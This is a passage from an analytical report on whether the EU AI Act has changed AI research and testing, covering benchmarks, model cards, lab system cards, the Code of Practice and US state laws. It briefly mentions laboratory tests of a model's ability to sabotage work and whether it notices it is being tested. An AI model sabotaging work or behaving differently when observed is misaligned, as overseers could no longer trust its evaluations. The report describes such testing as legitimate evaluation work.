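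Even a good detection tool doesn't prove that a developer obeyed the opt-outs it found. Website owners can check their server records for visits from a named crawler, but they cannot see what a developer took from somebody else's dataset. The third draft of the Code included a measure for companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether whoever had collected such data had followed robots.txt, but the final version has no separate measure for this. A publisher whose articles reached a model through another company's dataset would therefore need, as evidence, access to the training records or a passage of its own text produced by the model.

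## Has research moved since the Act was adopted, and was the Act the cause?

Since the EU adopted the Act in 2024, lawyers and policy scholars have written far more about AI regulation, and researchers have built several benchmarks that carry the Act's name. There is much less evidence that engineers now study different properties of AI models, or measure them better, because of the law.

### Who is writing about the Act?

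*AI spring and its regulation discourse* (Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica, 2026) counted 209 articles on AI regulation and public governance from 2018 to 2025. The annual number rose from three in 2018 to 26 in 2023, 45 in 2024 and 86 in 2025.

The search counted an article only if it contained terms for AI, for a legal concern such as accountability or transparency, for government or public policy, and for an institution or rule such as "European Union", "OECD" or "EU AI Act". This is a sensible way to study writing about governance, but it reveals little about technical research. The search would miss an engineer's paper on a better test of whether a language model's explanations are true, unless the paper also discussed governance and mentioned such an institution or rule. It would easily find a law professor's article on the same problem. Legal and policy analysis dominated all seven topics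 that Debelak and colleagues identified, and technical work was a minority in each.

The study also has no comparison topic. Writing about AI in general grew after the release of ChatGPT, and nobody could use the phrase "EU AI Act" before the Act was proposed. Still, the Act very probably caused some of the growth, since many of these articles are about European rules.

There seems to be no similar count of technical papers that cite the Act, but *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (2026) scored 70 works on language models in transport against eight of the Act's requirements that researchers can influence, such as defining accuracy metrics and testing against attacks. The highest-scoring category, accuracy and robustness, averaged only 2.3 on a five-point scale. A few works scored 5, so thorough testing was possible. The low scores suggest that most researchers in this field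 were not working on what the Act requires. They don't show whether testing has become more common, and they are not breaches of the Act, which mostly does not apply to research.

The rules of a major conference show change over time more clearly. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) named the GDPR, copyright and terms of use in its policy on legal compliance, and in 2025 it added the EU AI Act. The current version, ICML's *Research Ethics*, makes authors responsible for complying with the Act "where applicable" and lists eight banned practices, such as inferring people's emotions at work. The Act plainly caused this change, but authors can comply by avoiding the banned practices, without measuring anything.

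### Benchmarks that carry the Act's name

Several of the new benchmarks test whether a language model understands the law. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) offers a dataset for judging software that helps with compliance tasks, such as working out which of the Act's risk levels applies to a system. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well models judge whether another system complies. Nobody would have built these benchmarks without the Act, but they measure knowledge of the law rather than properties such as robustness. The same is true of the 110 questions that Virgolin and colleagues put to AI assistants.

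Such benchmarks need correct answers, and courts have supplied hardly any. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), which tests how models apply privacy rules, had no real court cases under the Act to use. Instead, it went through every possible choice in the official compliance checker, an online questionnaire, and had GPT-4o write invented cases from the results. A model therefore does well on these cases if it agrees with the questionnaire, and it could lose marks for reasoning more carefully where the questionnaire simplifies the law.

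Other projects test how models themselves behave. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) ranks 17 models on respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of harmful actions, "in conformity with the EU AI Act". That description overstates the link to the Act, which does not require a model to support democracy or get history right. In the preliminary results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 81 points and GPT-5.4 Mini fifth with 74. These totals match the average of the three scores listed beside them, and one of those scores was 100 for all of the top five models. Without it, the two models would have had 71 and 60.5. Near-perfect scores on COMPL-AI's privacy and copyright tests also made models look better and more alike.

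The non-profit foundation Aithos built a larger test, LARA, with more than 3,000 scenarios about the Act and European privacy law. According to the trade publication ActuIA, Aithos concluded in May 2026 that no leading model reached an acceptable level of compliance. The Act sets no such level for a model's answers, so Aithos had to choose one. No regulator has accredited the test.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) converts each test result to a band from 0 to 4 and reports eight dimensions separately, including robustness, transparency and human oversight, so that an average doesn't hide bad results. Some failures override all other results in a dimension. For example, an AI agent that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets 0 for safety, however well it does on the other safety tests. Raza and colleagues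 link their framework to the Act but have not yet validated it on systems in use.

### Is anyone else using these tests?

A benchmark influences a field only when people other than its makers adopt it. The best example so far is the French bank BNP Paribas, which built its review dashboard on COMPL-AI's requirements. According to Quériaux and colleagues, the bank wanted the dashboard because engineers ran the tests, but the managers who approved a model saw only a summary slide. When one reviewer asked which tests had produced a score of 0.50 for telling users that they are talking to an AI, somebody had to search a 209-line log for the ten relevant answers.

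In a trial with ten participants, the average time to answer a question about a model's results fell from 56 seconds with the raw files to 30 seconds with the dashboard. Participants also got more of the facts right with the dashboard. Most of them were research staff, not the compliance reviewers the bank built the dashboard for. Everyone used the two formats in the same order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The trial tested how well people could read the results, not whether COMPL-AI's tests are good evidence about a model.

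The bank's use of COMPL-AI shows that a regulated company found the suite's list of requirements helpful. But a bank has its own reasons to check customer-facing software, and might have built something similar without the Act. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists COMPL-AI, but a listing doesn't show that anyone uses it. No benchmark built for the Act has yet become a shared target for rival laboratories, as word error rate was in DARPA's speech programme.

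### What do ordinary developers say about compliance?

Most developers who share AI models publicly do so on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, datasets and demonstrations. Owners usually describe each one on a page called a card. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million cards in September 2026 and found that 1,394, or about one in 3,000, referred to the Act in a relevant way.

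Of these, 1,129 said that the owner complied with the Act or stated who was responsible for complying, often in a sentence or two. Owners seldom explained how they had complied. One argued that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training had used too little computing power, but the threshold for computing power came from non-binding Commission guidelines, not the Act.

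The number of mentions does not measure how many developers break the law, because many of the models and demonstrations on the site probably have few or no duties under the Act, and companies may keep legal documents elsewhere. Still, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues say that reports of GDPR compliance are common by comparison. They also cite a study by Mamirov and colleagues, who compared 100 model cards with the documentation that the Act will require for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability.

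Users can complain on the site's discussion pages, which might put some pressure on owners. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged a breach of the Act. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as a spammer in three.

### What do the leading laboratories report?

When the largest developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Developers who sign the Code of Practice agree to give the AI Office a similar document, called a model report. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice* called these reports "basically system cards".

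Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers much of what the Act requires, including tests of the model's safeguards, its dangerous capabilities, its ability to sabotage work, and whether it notices that it is being tested. But Anthropic writes that its Responsible Scaling Policy "mandated" the tests of dangerous capabilities. The summaries of its *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) and Claude Opus 5 (2026) also put evaluations under this policy first. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023, six months before the European Parliament voted for the Act, so it would probably have run many of these tests without the Act. The cards don't settle whether the Act changed Anthropic's testing, because a company may prefer to credit its own policy and can tell the AI Office things that it does not publish.

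Other companies had also begun before the rules applied. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford, compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies were already doing voluntarily. Yet CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the final Code goes "far beyond current industry practices". Both can be right, because the drafters could take different measures from different companies, and a company that had to follow all of them would be doing much more than before.

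The Code's rule on elicitation could raise the standard of testing. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capabilities, and a developer that does it poorly may wrongly conclude that its model is safe. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, such as giving the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this rule with what eight developers had reported. Reported practices include flexible limits on how much text a model may produce and allowing five attempts at a task. Five attempts can greatly change a result, because a model with a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

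When the Code appeared, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would push developers towards "measurably safer practices". Testing this would require comparing the same companies' methods before and after the duties applied, and also looking at companies that did not sign. A comparison at one date can show which companies lag behind, but not whether the Code has made them improve.

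### From a duty to comply to a research programme

In December 2023, before the Act was final, Hovy (2023), in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?*, called it a likely "blessing for AI research". Hovy, a computer scientist at Bocconi University, expected its requirements to create a need for new methods and fundamental research. The general argument has four steps:

1. Firms have to comply with the Act.
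2. They need tests in order to comply.
3. Somebody has to do research to produce those tests.
4. Researchers will therefore do it.

The Act applies to anyone who supplies the EU market, wherever they are based. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and they can escape the Act only by staying out of that market. Some will do so for products that earn little. The owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 explained on Hugging Face that it had retired them partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. Retiring them changed practice but required no research. A company is much less likely to withdraw its best new model from the whole EU, so the first step holds for those models. Most firms with high-risk systems have until December 2027 or later to comply.

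A more serious problem for the second step is that developers can meet much of what the Code requires by describing what they do or intend, without a new test. METR's (2025) sample safety framework marks the passages that derive from the Code or the Act, and its headings include staffing and money, a healthy risk culture, and record keeping. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, developers must also write down the principles a model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse to discuss, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation.

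Firms need tests to evaluate the most capable models and to declare a high-risk system's accuracy, but a well-written manual may be enough to satisfy the duty on explanations.

Even a firm that needs a test may not need new research. BNP Paribas took its tests of language models from public benchmarks and had human reviewers assess explainability and corrigibility. Public benchmarks go out of date as models learn their questions or get nearly all of them right, so somebody has to keep making new ones. That is a good reason to expect steady work on accuracy and dangerous capabilities, but little reason to expect a first test of explainability, because a bank that can use reviewers has little need to pay a laboratory to develop one.

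The last step assumes that researchers will work on the measurements the law needs. Robin Staab, one of COMPL-AI's authors, said in Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?* that developers and researchers had put general capabilities ahead of requirements such as fairness. Capability scores still bring publications, customers and jobs, and a European law does not change that for most people in the field. But seven teams were enough for the first shared task on removing names from medical records, and a few well-funded groups could create a test for a property in the Act if they had suitable data and an agreed right answer.

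Some of these groups include researchers outside Europe. Raza and colleagues work at the Vector Institute in Toronto, and two of the seven people behind BNP Paribas's dashboard are at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada. The Act can therefore interest researchers it doesn't govern, although two examples are too few to tell how often this happens.

### Other reasons to test AI models

Researchers had begun testing models for safety well before the Act's duties applied. The surge in safety benchmarks in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT, and laboratories were writing their own safety policies that year. Lindsey likewise attributes the recent choices of Anthropic's interpretability team to problems with the company's own models.

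Governments outside Europe have also become more concerned. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026) reports that AI's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software had caught the attention of governments, regulators and businesses. It also reports that President Trump had signed an executive order on the cybersecurity of the most advanced systems. An AI company would therefore want good tests of its model's hacking ability even if it had no European customers.

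American states now regulate many of the companies the EU AI Act covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. A company can use much of one safety framework to comply with all these laws, so a framework published today is poor evidence that any one of them influenced the company.

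None of the state laws was in force in 2025, so they cannot explain what developers did that year unless companies prepared early. They are also not entirely separate from the Act. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, expect a "Brussels effect", in which other governments follow European rules. If state legislators borrowed from the EU, the Act would be indirectly responsible for part of their laws' influence.

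If the Act had a large effect of its own, that effect should be easiest to see on properties for which there is less demand from other sources. Two examples are explanations for rejected job applicants and opt-outs from AI training, which these three state laws do not cover. No shared test has appeared for either one, while tests of dangerous capabilities, which laboratories and American legislators also want, have advanced much further. So far, the Act seems mostly to have strengthened demand that already existed.

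The EU's tender for tests of systemic risks is an exception, because the AI Office is paying people to build the tests. The comparison is also partly unfair to the Act, because legislators postponed the high-risk duties, leaving employers and software companies with little reason yet to pay for better explanations.

### Could the Act hold researchers back?

The Act calls for better tests, but it could also discourage the people who would develop them. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Wernick and Meding, of the University of Tübingen, argue that this exemption is narrower than it looks. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use or using it oneself. The term does not cover placing a system on the market, and under the Act a product can be on the market even if it is free.

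A university group could therefore build a CV sorter and study it in the laboratory under the research exemption, but could lose the exemption by uploading the sorter for anyone to download. Machine learning conferences encourage this kind of sharing so that other people can check the results. The exemption for open-source software would not help, because it excludes high-risk systems. In principle the group could then have the same risk management, documentation and maintenance duties as a company.

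The most important objection is that the Act's definition of the market covers only commercial activity, which excludes a university that gives its work away. Wernick and Meding reply that, under EU guidance, this depends on the case, and non-profit organisations sometimes count as commercial. They add that the Act is meant to bind public bodies, which a narrow definition of "commercial" would exempt. This second point is weaker than it seems, because a public authority that builds a system for its own use puts it into service. The Act can therefore apply to the authority without treating a university's free upload as commercial.

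Wernick and Meding argue that the EU's fundamental right to freedom of science might not be enough to protect publication, because the Act protects science through specific exemptions that don't mention it. They also argue that the Act can apply to research results even if these are not products, because it covers harm to fundamental rights as well as product safety, and research systems can cause such harm too. They agree that some research may be too dangerous to publish, but think that rules written for manufacturers are a bad way to decide which.

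They report no case of a researcher being fined, and they consider research organisations an unlikely target. They worry that university lawyers will advise against publishing when the law is unclear. They put the probability that the Act will affect research above 50%, mainly because the GDPR caused problems for medical research that took years to appear. That judgement is based on one precedent. The GDPR directly governs the patient data that medical researchers use every day, whereas the Act exempts much of what AI researchers do.

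The effect on measurement would depend on what researchers want to share. A benchmark made of questions and answers is neither an AI system nor a model, so sharing one should carry little risk under the Act. Sharing a test of explanations is riskier. To test an explanation tool, researchers might want to release a CV sorter with a known fault, such as a hidden preference for certain postcodes, and challenge others to detect it. If they added a web page where people could try the sorter, they would be offering a complete system for one of the Act's high-risk uses.

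Wernick and Meding suggest ways to lower the risk. Researchers could publish only the model's weights, since the high-risk duties apply to systems, or state clearly that the release is for research. They could also restrict other uses in the licence, but a general-purpose model limited to research would no longer count as open source under the Act. None of these methods is certain to work. In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission accepted that researchers need guidelines on the exemptions, although it was thinking mainly of medical AI.
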